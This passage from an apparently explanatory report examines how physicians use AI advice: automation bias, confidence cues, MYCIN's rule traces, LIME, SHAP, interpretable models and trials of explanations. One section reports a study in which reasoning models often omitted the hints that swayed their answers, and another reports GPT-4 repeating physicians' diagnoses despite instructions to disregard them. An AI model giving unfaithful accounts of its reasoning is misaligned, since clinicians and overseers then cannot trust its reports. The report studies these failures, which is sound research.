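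Showing the system's confidence can help if that confidence is lower when the system is wrong. In the example, the physician and the system disagree on 30 cases. Suppose the system marks some answers as uncertain, and she keeps her own answer in those cases and follows the system in the others. If the marks fall on 6 of the 10 cases where the system is wrong and 3 of the 20 where it is right, together they get 60 + 17 + 6 = 83 cases right, more than either alone. If the marks fall at random, on 3 of the 10 and 6 of the 20, they get 77 right.

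On average, displaying the AI's confidence had no significant benefit in the meta-analysis's experiments. The displays may have been uninformative, people may have ignored them, or they may have helped in some tasks and hurt in others. Participants in the eardrum study saw a probability for each diagnosis and still followed the wrong ones. Those probabilities were made up, so participants could not have used them to spot errors, but real systems can also assign high confidence to wrong answers.

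Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a more elaborate warning. They randomly assigned 72 physicians with AI training to diagnose six written cases with or without a nudge, a cue that steers people's attention without restricting their choices. All could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained deliberate, clinically significant errors.

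The nudge had two parts. One showed physicians ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, to give them realistic expectations. The other rated ChatGPT's recommendation for each case with a number and a coloured traffic light. This rating averaged the scores of three language models from different families, so it did not rely on ChatGPT's assessment of its own advice.

Physicians who saw the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with a plausible range from 1.4 to 13.9. This is the most direct evidence that a warning can reduce the damage from wrong advice. Qazi and colleagues gave the general figure and the rating for each case together, so the trial can't show whether the general figure helped or only the rating did. The rating seems more useful in principle, since a general figure is the same for good and bad recommendations.

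The traffic light also depends on other models detecting the error. The researchers inserted these errors on purpose, and other models may detect them more easily than ChatGPT's own mistakes, some of which those models might also make. A hospital would need to test the ratings on naturally occurring errors and count how often a red light made physicians reject good advice.

### Training and feedback

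The 44 physicians in Pakistan had all taken a course that included critical evaluation of AI output, but errors in that output still misled them. Sánchez points out that the trial included no untrained physicians for comparison, so the course might still have reduced the effect.

General advice to be critical may help less than practice with a particular system. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 papers in the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues. The typical participant attended one session, had no practice, judged about 30 cases and was never told the right answers. Under these conditions, people can't learn when the AI tends to be wrong.

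Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions in which participants learned the right answer after each case. With this feedback, participants and the AI together did slightly better than the better of the two alone (g = 0.12). Without it, they did slightly worse (g = −0.17). Both estimates were compatible with no difference. The gap between conditions with and without feedback was larger when the AI also explained its outputs, and explanations without feedback were associated with worse results.

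Berger and colleagues call this evidence tentative because no experiment in the set gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others. The studies with feedback may also have differed from the rest in other ways. But it is clear how feedback could help, since a user who sees where the AI fails can learn to raise b on those cases without lowering a on the rest.

Feedback is also harder to provide in practice than in an experiment. A radiologist may learn only months later that she missed a cancer, and a physician may never hear from a patient who recovered without the right diagnosis. Campagner and colleagues suggest training users on examples of AI errors and on simulated disagreements. A hospital could build such exercises from old cases with known outcomes and repeat them whenever the developer updates the model.

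Users also need to keep the skill to recognise errors. Sánchez describes a study of 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres. In the three months before the centres introduced AI, the endoscopists found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of colonoscopies. In the three months after, the rate was 22.4% in colonoscopies they performed without AI. The study compared two periods rather than randomised groups, so a change in patients could explain some of the drop. If AI was the cause, regular use can make users worse at the judgement that b measures.

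### Can the benefit outweigh the errors it causes?

A hospital might accept some automation bias if the system helps more often than it misleads. In the eardrum study, advice raised accuracy from 67% to 83% when it was right and lowered it from 41% to 25% when it was wrong. The gain and the loss were both 16 percentage points, but the advice was right for 18 photographs and wrong for three, so overall accuracy rose from 64% to 75%. If people reacted the same way at any error rate, the advice would have raised overall accuracy whenever it was right more than half the time.

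Participants were seeing the photographs for the second time when they got the advice, which could explain part of the gain. They also stayed well below the 86% that the invented system achieved alone.

A large Swedish trial of breast screening, Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI), provides stronger evidence. Researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported reading or to standard reading, in which two radiologists read each image. Sánchez reports that AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the standard group, and reduced the reading workload by 44%. Cancers that surfaced between screening rounds, some of which the readers may have missed, were no more common with AI (1.55 per 1,000 women) than without it (1.76).

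These totals already include any cancer that a radiologist overlooked because the AI did not mark it, so any automation bias in the trial did not cancel the benefit. Sánchez also cites a trial of 685 colonoscopy patients in which AI raised the share with a detected adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%. Neither trial measured whether fewer people died of cancer.

But average accuracy can hide harm. A system that prevents ten unnecessary biopsies and causes two missed cancers makes eight fewer errors overall, but few patients would consider that an improvement. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore recommend weighting errors by how much harm they do. *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026) adds that an overall gain can hide a loss for one group of patients.

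The trade-off also doesn't justify errors that a better design could prevent. If the nudge that Qazi and colleagues tested works outside an experiment, a hospital could keep most of the benefit of advice while reducing the harm from bad advice.

### What does a person add when the AI is far stronger?

Suppose a newer system gets 95 of the 100 cases right and the physician still gets 70. Both are right in 68 cases, only the system in 27, only the physician in 2, and neither in 3. She can now improve on the system in just two cases. If she recognises both, she loses the benefit by wrongly overruling the system in two of the 27 cases that only it gets right. If she recognises only one, she loses the benefit with a single wrong decision to overrule it.

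Few people are likely to be that selective. In the earlier trial by Goh and colleagues, GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%, but physicians with access to it scored 76%.

A person can still contribute facts that the system doesn't have. The psychologist Paul Meehl is the source of the term "broken leg" cases, for situations in which someone rightly overrules a formula. A formula may accurately predict that a man will go to the cinema on Friday, but anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg can make a better prediction. Similarly, a physician may know that a patient stopped taking a drug last week. She should overrule the system because of that fact, not because its answer feels wrong.

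A user may also help by preventing rare but disastrous errors, even if she lowers average accuracy somewhat. Vaccaro and colleagues give this as a reason to keep people involved in diagnosis and bail decisions. But she can prevent those errors only if she recognises them, and the experiments with radiologists give little reason to assume that she will.

Another option is to divide the work so that the person and the system each do the parts they are better at. Only three of the experiments in the meta-analysis assigned parts of the task in advance. They showed an average gain over the better of the two alone (g = 0.22), but with so few results, this could easily be due to chance. For some tasks, a hospital may not need a person to check each output. Sánchez describes a trial of 900 people with diabetes in which a system screened for eye disease without a specialist reviewing its results.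 The system correctly identified 87.2% of those with the disease and 90.7% of those without it.

Ferrario and colleagues argue that researchers should also count the time, effort and training needed to improve accuracy. If the physician spends ten minutes reviewing each of the 100 cases, she works almost 17 hours to correct at most two errors.

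## Why can users not see how a recommendation was reached?

Users can review a recommendation more quickly if they can see the reasons for it, and physicians wanted such reasons long before learned models were common. *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes* (Teach and Shortliffe, 1981) asked 146 physicians to rate 15 statements about what a computer consultant should be able to do, from −2 (unimportant) to +2 (important).

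| A computer consultant should... | Average rating |
|---|---|
| explain its diagnostic and treatment decisions | 1.42 |
| be available at any time and place | 1.14 |
| display common sense | 0.75 |
| demand little effort to learn or use | 0.35 |
| never make an error in treatment planning | −0.25 |
| never make an incorrect diagnosis | −0.45 |
| become the standard for acceptable medical practice | −0.80 |

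The physicians rated explanation highest and never making a wrong diagnosis second lowest. The low rating does not mean that they would have accepted an inaccurate system, since human colleagues could not meet a standard of perfect diagnosis either.

The sample was not typical of American physicians. Of the 146 respondents, 85 had registered for a course on medical computing at Stanford and were presumably interested in the subject. The other 61 were those who replied from a random sample of 149 physicians in Stanford's faculty and affiliated practices. Teach and Shortliffe admitted in a footnote that they could not be certain the results applied to the whole country, but elsewhere in the paper they saw no reason to expect a national survey to differ much. The survey also recorded only what physicians wanted, which may differ from what they would use.

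### How MYCIN displayed its reasoning

MYCIN could already explain itself to some extent. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, another chapter of the project's history, traces this feature to debugging. Shortliffe added a command that displayed the current rule as LISP code. The team then realised that an English version of the rule would give physicians a partial justification for the program's questions. Randall Davis later expanded the command into two, WHY and HOW.

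Scott and colleagues reproduce a consultation in which MYCIN asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. When the physician types WHY, MYCIN displays its current goal, which is to determine the organism's category, and lists what it has established so far: the organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped and able to grow with or without oxygen. It then prints the rule it is trying to apply, which states that if the patient did not catch the infection in hospital, there is strong evidence (0.8) that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae.

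Typing WHY again moves up one level, to the reason MYCIN needs the category, which is to identify the organism. HOW moves down. If the physician asks how MYCIN reached its conclusion about the oxygen, it names the rule it used, and if she asks how it got the gram stain, it reports that she entered the result herself.

MYCIN could show how it reached a recommendation because it recorded every goal it pursued, the rules it tried for each goal, and whether each rule succeeded. This kind of explanation is called a rule trace. It is almost guaranteed to be accurate, because the rules MYCIN prints are the ones it used.

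### What the rules left out

William Clancey joined the MYCIN project in January 1975 and soon found a rule that said not to prescribe tetracycline, an antibiotic, if the patient is less than 8 years old. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (Clancey, 1993), he recalls that he knew what all the words meant but not why the rule was correct.

*Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* (Clancey, 1983) explains the reasoning behind MYCIN's rule against prescribing tetracycline to children. The drug settles in a child's growing bones and permanently discolours the teeth, which is harmful enough to rule it out. MYCIN could give the right advice without this reasoning, so nobody had put it in the program, and a trace of the rules could not show it to users.

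Clancey discovered how much MYCIN's explanations left out when he built GUIDON, a program that used MYCIN's rules to teach medical students. He had expected to reuse the explanations and was surprised by how little they could help a student. They lacked both the medical reasons for the rules and the strategy behind the order in which MYCIN considered things. A rule's author might deliberately place one condition before another, but the program did not record why. Sometimes the order was arbitrary, because MYCIN tried the rules for a goal in numerical order and could ask one question before another only because someone had entered the rule for that question first.

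A trace could even mislead a reader about what mattered medically. Some of MYCIN's rules applied if the patient was over 17 and an alcoholic. The age condition had nothing to do with infection. It was there to keep the program from asking about a child's drinking, but in print it looked just like the conditions that were medically relevant.

Adding the missing reasons is hard because each step in the tetracycline explanation can be explained further, down to the chemistry of how the drug binds to bone. Clancey thought that an explanation satisfies people when it connects to something they already understand. He wrote a program that restated MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis as steps in the usual course of an infection. Its explanation for the rule about alcoholism was that alcoholics can inhale organisms from the mouth and throat into their lungs and have weaker defences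 against infection.

An explanation can be satisfying and still be false. For years, medical students learned that bacteria "eat" glucose, which helped them remember that low glucose in the spinal fluid suggests bacterial meningitis. Research later discredited the explanation, although the association still holds.

These gaps matter less to an experienced physician, who knows how tetracycline affects teeth and may only need a reminder. Wallis and Shortliffe note that MYCIN did not tailor its explanations to the goals or characteristics of the person asking. By 1993, Clancey had concluded that a system's transparency depends on how its design relates to the practices of the people who use it.

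### Secrecy, lack of knowledge and complexity

*How the machine thinks* (Burrell, 2016) distinguishes three reasons why people may be unable to see how systems such as credit scoring and fraud detection work. A company or government may deliberately keep the system secret, people may lack the technical knowledge to understand it, or the system may be opaque because of the nature and scale of machine learning itself.

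Suppose a bank refuses someone a loan on the advice of a scoring program. If the formula is secret, the bank could publish it. If the formula is public but the applicant can't read it, someone with training could explain it to her. If the program is a neural network with millions of weights, publishing it may still not tell her why she was refused, because even experts can't follow the calculation.

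A system can have all of these problems at once, which makes it easy to blame the wrong one. A company might claim that its model is too complex to explain when it is really protecting a trade secret.

### Why learned models are harder to follow

Anyone with a copy of a neural network can print every multiplication and addition that led to an output. This trace of the computation would be complete, but it would be far less useful than MYCIN's because nobody could read it as an argument about the patient.

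One difficulty is that the parts of the network interact. In a simple scoring model, fever might always add two points and low blood pressure three, so a physician can see how much each contributed. Now suppose that f is 1 if the patient has a fever and 0 otherwise, p is 1 if her blood pressure is low and 0 otherwise, and a unit in a network calculates

h = max(0, f + p − 1).

A unit in a network might output 1 if a patient has both fever and low blood pressure, and 0 if the patient has only one of them. Fever then changes the output only when blood pressure is low. One such unit is easy to understand, but a large network passes the outputs of thousands of units into thousands more, so the effect of a single finding can depend on almost everything else about the patient.

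The quantities inside the network also usually lack names. MYCIN's developers wrote an English phrase for each clinical parameter, and the program used these phrases to print its rules. In a network that classifies skin lesions, developers label the images and the diagnoses, but training sets everything in between. A unit might respond to a mixture of edge, colour and texture that dermatologists have no word for.

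Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2026), in *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI*, apply Anders Søgaard's distinction between inference opacity and training opacity to medical systems. A model has inference opacity if experts who inspect it can't tell why, in general, it gives a particular output for a particular input. It has training opacity if they can't tell how its weights resulted from its training data.

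Inference opacity can come from size alone. A model might store, for each of a million possible findings, how often that finding occurred in past patients with the disease. No physician could keep track of all the numbers that affect one prediction, so the model has inference opacity. But anyone with the records could recalculate any one of those numbers by counting patients, so the model does not have training opacity.

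Neural networks typically have both. Training adjusts the weights a little after each small batch of cases, and each adjustment depends on all the weights at that moment. Hatherley and colleagues note that tiny changes to the data, or even to the order of the cases, can affect the result. A developer who saved the data, the order and the random starting values could in principle repeat the training and get the same weights, but she still wouldn't know why a particular weight came out at, say, 0.37.

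Developers have tried to address the problem with post hoc explanations from methods such as LIME and SHAP, and with interpretable models that people can follow from start to finish.

### The reasons a language model gives

When a physician asks a language model why it recommended a drug, the explanation may be sensible and well written without describing what led to the recommendation. The model generates the explanation in the same way as the rest of its text, by predicting what comes next. Unlike MYCIN, it has no record of goals and rules to consult.

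Researchers call an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects the reasoning that determined the output, whether or not that reasoning is correct. A medically sound argument is unfaithful if it had no effect on the model's answer.

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text can affect the answer because the model uses it as input for what it writes next, so it is probably more informative than a justification added afterwards, though it can still leave out something important.

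In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning mentions what influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had very probably influenced it, and a faithful account would mention the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

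Both models date from early 2025, so these percentages may not apply to newer ones. A model can also follow a hint without working anything out in writing. It might reveal more of its reasoning on a problem it can't solve without intermediate steps.

The trial by Everett and colleagues found a similar influence in a medical task, where GPT-4 often repeated the physician's initial diagnoses despite instructions to disregard them. A physician who read the model's arguments for her own diagnosis could therefore mistake them for independent confirmation. The trial did not measure how often the model's stated reasons mentioned this influence.

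A system's stated reasoning can also be wrong even when its answer is correct. *Predicting without explaining, or when algorithmic opacity muddies the waters* (Barot, 2024) describes a study by Jin and colleagues of a model that diagnosed cases from medical images. The model had to describe the image, recall relevant medical knowledge, reason through the case and choose a diagnosis from a list. It was very accurate and sometimes outperformed physicians, but it often misinterpreted the image and gave flawed reasoning for a correct diagnosis.

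This reasoning wasn't clearly unfaithful. The model may have reasoned badly and reached the right diagnosis by luck, or it may have used other information in the question. Either way, Barot warns that a physician who relies on the flawed reasoning could reject a correct answer. The study is from 2024, and newer models may interpret images better.

Hatherley and colleagues point out that human experts' explanations often don't match how they reached their judgements either, yet people rely on them. Clancey similarly found that physicians often could not explain why rules they believed and followed were correct. But a physician has usually had years to learn when to trust a colleague's explanations. She has no such experience with a new model, and the developer may replace it before she gains any.

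A language model's reasons can still be useful if the physician treats them as arguments to check. If the model recommends a lower dose because the patient's kidneys are failing, the physician can look up the kidney tests and judge the argument on its merits, regardless of how the model produced it. But this check won't reveal an influence on the recommendation that the stated reasons omit.

### What different people need to know

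NIST, the American standards institute, gives an example of two people using the same weather model. One, who has no technical training, sees that the probability of rain is almost nil and goes to the beach. The other, a meteorologist who also understands data science, examines the coefficients in the model's equations, recognises signs of an approaching cold front and makes other plans. Seeing the coefficients would probably not have helped the first person.

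A physician judging one case mainly needs to know whether this recommendation is sound, and a bare score gives her little help with that. Barot cites a 1999 study by Goodwin and Fildes in which people given reliable marketing forecasts tended to ignore them or make them worse by adjusting them. Goodwin and Fildes noted that the form of the forecasts made them difficult to evaluate. To check a number, the user has to know what the scale means and which values are critical, and may then have to repeat the whole calculation.

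The difficulty is greatest when the physician and the system disagree. Suppose she thinks a lesion is basal cell carcinoma and the system outputs "melanoma". If a human consultant disagreed with her, she could find out whether he had noticed something she missed or was unaware of a test result. Hatherley and colleagues describe the worry that without access to the system's reasons, she can't rationally resolve the disagreement. They also point out that information about the system's reliability can help her justify accepting or overriding its output. But even if she knows the system is right 90% of the time, she can't tell from that whether it is right about this lesion.

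The kind of explanation that helps users depends on their experience. *Using Explanation Facilities in Healthcare Expert Systems* (Darlington, 2008) reviews research in which experts tended to use explanations to resolve disagreements, verify conclusions and explore other diagnoses. Non-experts, such as trainee physicians, were more likely to use them for learning, and they used definitions and the deeper reasons that MYCIN lacked.

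Developers need to find out what a model has learned, including things they never intended. Nautilus, a science magazine, recounts how researchers built several models to advise on patients with pneumonia. The neural networks were the most accurate, but another method produced readable rules. One of those rules was to send patients with asthma home, although asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. The hospital had sent such patients straight to intensive care, where they did so well that asthma looked harmless in the data. The neural networks could have learned the same pattern, but nobody could have spotted it by reading their weights.

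An auditor who checks a system for a regulator or a hospital usually cares more about its pattern of errors than about the reasons for one output. She can learn a lot without understanding the weights, for example by comparing error rates between groups of patients, or by changing one fact in a loan application to see whether the score moves. Barot lists other information that developers can supply, such as the conditions under which they designed and tested the system, its known limitations, and the tasks it does poorly. The developers' secrecy may hinder an auditor more than the system's complexity does.

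The person affected by a decision often never sees the system. Someone refused a loan may want to know which facts counted against her, whether they were correct, and what she could change before applying again. A patient may want to know why he needs a drug and what it might do to him. Darlington describes OPADE, a European system from the 1990s that used a stored description of each reader to tailor its explanations of a prescription to physicians, nurses and patients. Some laws now entitle people to an explanation of certain decisions, but even a complete printout of a million weights would not answer the loan applicant's questions.

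## Do explanations lead to better decisions?

Developers can either keep an opaque model and use a separate method to explain its outputs, which is called post hoc explanation, or replace it with an interpretable model. Either way, they hope that physicians who see the reasons will accept more of the good advice and reject more of the bad.

### LIME

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro et al., 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which explains one prediction at a time. It works with any model because it uses only the model's inputs and outputs.

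Suppose a model predicts that a patient has a high risk of sepsis. LIME makes many altered copies of her record, for example with a lower temperature or a higher blood pressure, and runs the model on each copy. It then fits a weighted sum of a few features to the results, giving more importance to the copies that most resemble the original record. The features with the largest weights are the explanation. Even if the model is complicated, a simple formula can often approximate it for patients who are nearly alike, just as a short piece of a curve is almost straight.

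This explanation may not hold for the next patient. For the network unit described earlier, LIME would show that fever matters for a patient with low blood pressure but not for one with normal blood pressure.

When the input is text, LIME removes words and records how the model's output changes. *A Survey of Explainable AI* (2023) describes a model that sorted newsgroup messages by whether they were about Christianity or atheism, and classified 92.4% of the test messages correctly. LIME revealed that the model relied on quirks of the dataset, such as the word "Posting" in the message headers. It would have failed on ordinary documents, but its test accuracy could not reveal this because the test messages had the same quirks.

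LIME's explanations can be unreliable. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) points out that LIME creates altered copies of the input by random sampling, which makes the result uncertain. A second run on the same patient and model may therefore rank the features differently. A developer can repeat the procedure and report only the features that keep appearing, but a physician who sees a single chart cannot tell how stable the ranking is.

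### SHAP

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) divides a prediction among the features that produced it. It uses the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley devised in the 1950s to divide what a group earns among its members. SHAP treats the features as the members and the change in predicted risk as the earnings. If a model uses only a patient's age and one laboratory value, SHAP divides that change between the two.

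| What the model knows | Predicted risk |
|---|---|
| Neither feature | 10% |
| Age only | 20% |
| Laboratory value only | 30% |
| Both | 60% |

The contribution of age depends on when we add it. If we add age first, the risk rises from 10% to 20%, or 10 points. If we add it after the laboratory value, the risk rises from 30% to 60%, or 30 points. The Shapley value is a feature's average contribution over all possible orders, so age contributes (10 + 30) / 2 = 20 points and the laboratory value contributes (20 + 40) / 2 = 30 points. Together they add up to the 50-point rise from 10% to 60%.

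For a model with n features, the contribution of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ],

where S runs over every set of features that leaves out i, |S| is the number of features in the set, and v(S) is the prediction when the model knows only those features. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. With 20 features, there are more than 500,000 such sets for each feature, so software often estimates the result.

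Most models can't run with a feature missing, so SHAP fills the gap with values from a reference group of patients and averages the predictions. The 10% in the example is therefore the average prediction for that group. If the developer chose a sicker group with an average of 50%, SHAP would have only 10 points to divide among the features for the same patient and the same model.

A SHAP chart shows how much each feature moved a prediction away from the average, but not whether the features interact. Suppose age alone adds 10 points and a laboratory value alone adds 20, but the two together add 50. SHAP splits the extra 20 points equally between them, so the chart shows 20 for age and 30 for the laboratory value. A model in which age always added 20 points and the laboratory value always added 30 would produce the same chart.

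The chart also doesn't show whether the prediction is right. The contributions would add up to 60% even if the patient's true risk were 5%. The chart doesn't identify causes either. *Cardiotoxicity of Anthracyclines and HER2‐Targeted Therapies*, a review of heart damage from cancer drugs, warns that a feature with a high SHAP value influences the model but does not necessarily cause the outcome. A treatment that lowers the laboratory value might lower the predicted risk without helping the patient.

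Clinicians may like these charts without fully understanding them. In the interviews in *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, professionals who treat heart disease liked the bars and colours because they were quick to read, although one said they did not know what a SHAP value was. Another approved of the chart because it ranked a familiar blood marker first, as they would have guessed. Such a match suggests that the model has learned something sensible, but it is weak evidence that the prediction for any one patient is right, because a wrong prediction can depend on the same marker.

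### Heat maps, counterfactuals and similar cases

For images, the usual explanation is a heat map, also called a saliency map, which highlights the areas that most influenced the output. Many methods calculate each area's influence from how much the output would change if that area changed slightly. Rudin, a critic of post hoc explanations whom Hatherley and colleagues quote, objects that such a map explains nothing "except where the network is looking". A dermatologist who sees a bright patch over a lesion can't tell whether the model responded to the lesion's colour, its edge or a ruler lying next to it.

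A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the output. For example, a bank might tell an applicant that it would have approved her loan if her income had been 3,000 euros higher. In *To explain or not to explain?*, Amann, Vetter and colleagues (2022) note that this form is easy to understand because people often explain things by contrast. They also note that useful counterfactuals can be hard to find and take a lot of computing. A refusal usually has many counterfactuals, and some don't help the applicant, such as one that would require her to be ten years older.

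An example-based explanation shows past cases that resemble the current one or that shaped the model's answer. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviews 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. In one of them, accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9% with example-based explanations. In another, 118 participants, who were not medical experts, understood counterfactual images better than LIME's highlighting and were more satisfied with them.

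### The case for interpretable models

Cynthia Rudin argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019) that developers should not use an opaque model for a high-stakes decision if an interpretable one will do. In her view, a post hoc explanation can't be completely faithful to the model, because if it were, it would be equivalent to the model and nobody would need the original. An explanation that matches the model in 90% of cases misdescribes it in the other 10%, and the user doesn't know which cases those are.

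Rudin's argument works well against explanations meant to stand in for the whole model, but it is weaker against more limited ones. The bank can run its model again with the higher income and confirm that the decision changes, so the counterfactual is exactly true of the model even though it leaves almost everything out. The argument shows only that a short explanation of a complicated model must be incomplete, but an omission can be as serious as an error if the user needed the missing information.

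One of her examples is COMPAS, a commercial program that some American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Its maker keeps the formula secret. Rudin and her colleagues used an algorithm to find a short list of rules that was about as accurate on data from a county in Florida. The list predicts a new arrest within two years if the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three prior offences. A judge can read these rules, check that the facts are right, and object to the use of age or sex.

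The best-known medical example is the pneumonia research mentioned earlier, in which a model learned that asthma lowers the risk of death. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem with a model of roughly this form:

score = base + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + f₃(blood pressure) + ...

The model also included some terms for pairs of features. The algorithm learns the shape of each function from the data, so the risk can stay flat until a certain age and then climb steeply, which a single weight for age could not express. A physician can view each function as a graph. The graph for asthma showed the false benefit, and the graphs for heart disease and a history of chest pain showed something similar, probably because these patients also received care quickly.

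Because each feature has its own term, the developers of such a model can delete or redraw the asthma term without changing the others. A neural network would have spread the same pattern over many weights. But somebody still has to recognise the mistake. Every physician knows that asthma is dangerous in a patient with pneumonia, but they might mistake a false curve for an obscure blood test as a new finding.

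### Does an interpretable model cost accuracy?

*Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* (Borra, Dey and colleagues, 2026) describes a fundamental trade-off between performance and transparency, and states that interpretable models often lack the capacity to handle medical images. Rudin calls the general trade-off a myth. She argues that when the data come as a table with meaningful columns, many models usually reach about the same accuracy, and at least one of them is likely to be simple. Caruana and colleagues' model supports her argument, since it predicted deaths from pneumonia about as well as less readable methods.

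Much of this disagreement arises because the two sides have different kinds of data in mind. A physician understands a column headed "asthma" before any modelling starts, but cannot interpret a single pixel. A weighted sum of a million pixels would be simple in form, but nobody could interpret it, and it would be inaccurate because a tumour can appear anywhere in the image.

Some researchers have tried to make image models more readable. ProtoPNet, one of the designs Ud Din and colleagues list, classifies an image by comparing parts of it with typical examples it has learned. A radiologist can see that the model matched a shadow to a known tumour, but not why it treats the two as similar, because an ordinary neural network calculates the similarity.

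Amann and colleagues point out that even a regression or a decision tree is interpretable only while it stays small and its inputs make sense to the reader. A hospital can choose between a readable model and an opaque one without settling the general dispute, by asking the developer to build both on the same data and report the difference in accuracy. The hospital may well prefer the readable model if it misses only one more case in 10,000, but 500 more would be hard to defend.

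### Experiments with and without explanations

To find out whether an explanation helps, researchers have to compare people who see only the AI's answer with people who also see an explanation. Medical studies often skip this comparison. In *Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool*, 20 physicians each predicted whether treatment would control the disease in ten lung cancer cases, first alone and then with a model's predictions and SHAP charts. Their accuracy rose from 57% to 65%. They saw the predictions and charts together, so the predictions alone might have helped just as much.

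Two studies from 2021 made the proper comparison and lowered expectations. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had 3,800 people estimate the prices of New York apartments with a model's help in a series of experiments. Everyone got the same predictions, but only some people could see how the model calculated them. The model used either two features or eight. People who could see how the two-feature model worked were better at predicting its output, but they did not follow it more closely when that would have helped them. People who could see how the model worked were also worse at noticing its large mistakes, and the researchers suspected that the extra information had overloaded them.

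In the other study, *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal and colleagues chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate, including judging whether a review was positive and answering questions from a law school admission test. People working with the AI did better than people or the AI alone, but explanations did not increase this gain. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong.

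Later experiments have often found that explanations add little or no accuracy beyond what people gain from seeing the AI's answer. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports that participants got 37.0% of answers right alone, 49.8% once they saw the AI's answer and 48.8% after they also saw an explanation. Their confidence rose after the explanation, although their accuracy did not. In one of the better studies in Ud Din and colleagues' review, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% with an explanatory heat map as well, but the last increase was not statistically significant.

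Across the whole review, 23 of the 34 studies that measured clinicians' decisions reported a benefit. But some of these studies compared explained AI with no AI, which mixes the effect of the explanation with that of the prediction. About two-thirds of the 51 studies had ten or fewer clinicians, and the reviewers rated about 60% of the 51 at high risk of bias.

The few studies that looked for harm had less encouraging results. Only six explicitly tested whether explanations protected clinicians from wrong predictions, and two found that they did. Both used explanations designed for this purpose, one of which presented contrasting arguments, as in a court. In another of the six, clinicians accepted 86% of the predictions that the researchers knew were wrong. In a study of breast cancer diagnosis with 28 clinicians, more detailed explanations were harder to understand and made diagnoses less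 accurate.

The review also includes a trial in which researchers gave 45 emergency physicians an accurate model's predictions, with heat maps, during their normal shifts. The physicians did not change their diagnoses.

### Explanations written by language models

A language model can explain its advice in ordinary prose, which might work better than bars and coloured patches. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues tested this with 320 people in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026). Participants read a description of a person and predicted either whether a student would pass a course or whether an adult earned more than a certain amount. All saw a prediction from GPT-4o, which was right about 70% of the time. One group saw only the prediction, and the others also read an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

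The explanations had no significant effect on accuracy, but people who read neutral explanations followed the AI significantly more often than those who saw only the prediction. In an unplanned analysis, much of this increase came from cases in which the AI was wrong. Extreme persuasion seemed to put some people off, and it made their decisions slower.

Participants learned the right answer after each case. Berger and colleagues had suggested that explanations may work better with this kind of feedback, but the explanations in this study were still not useful. Twenty cases may have been too few to learn from.

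Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) report a more favourable result in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose the same 20 cases, each from a short description and one or two scans. A control group had no AI, and the other groups received GPT-4's advice in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

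| Advice from GPT-4 | Gain over radiologists without AI | GPT-4's own accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 5.0 points (not significant) | 75% |
| List of five diagnoses | 2.5 points (not significant) | 65% for the first diagnosis, 80% for any of the five |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 12.2 points | 80% |

Radiologists who saw the reasoning behind a diagnosis were 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only the diagnosis, though the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to 14 points. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists spot errors, but some of their figures make this doubtful.

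GPT-4 was also more often right when it wrote out its reasoning, so the group shown the reasoning received better advice. In the cases where the advice was equally right or wrong in every format, accuracy was 94% with reasoning and 90% with a diagnosis only, and the researchers found no significant benefit from the reasoning. This comparison left out some of the cases in which the format might have mattered most. A separate analysis that adjusted for whether the advice was correct still favoured the reasoning.

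Seeing the reasoning did not make the radiologists noticeably better at rejecting wrong diagnoses. They followed 30% of them when they saw the reasoning and between 25% and 31% when they saw only a diagnosis. With the list of five, they did much worse, following at least 63% of the wrong first suggestions. When the diagnosis was correct, they accepted it about as often with flawed reasoning (94%) as with sound reasoning (91%), which suggests they were not checking each step.

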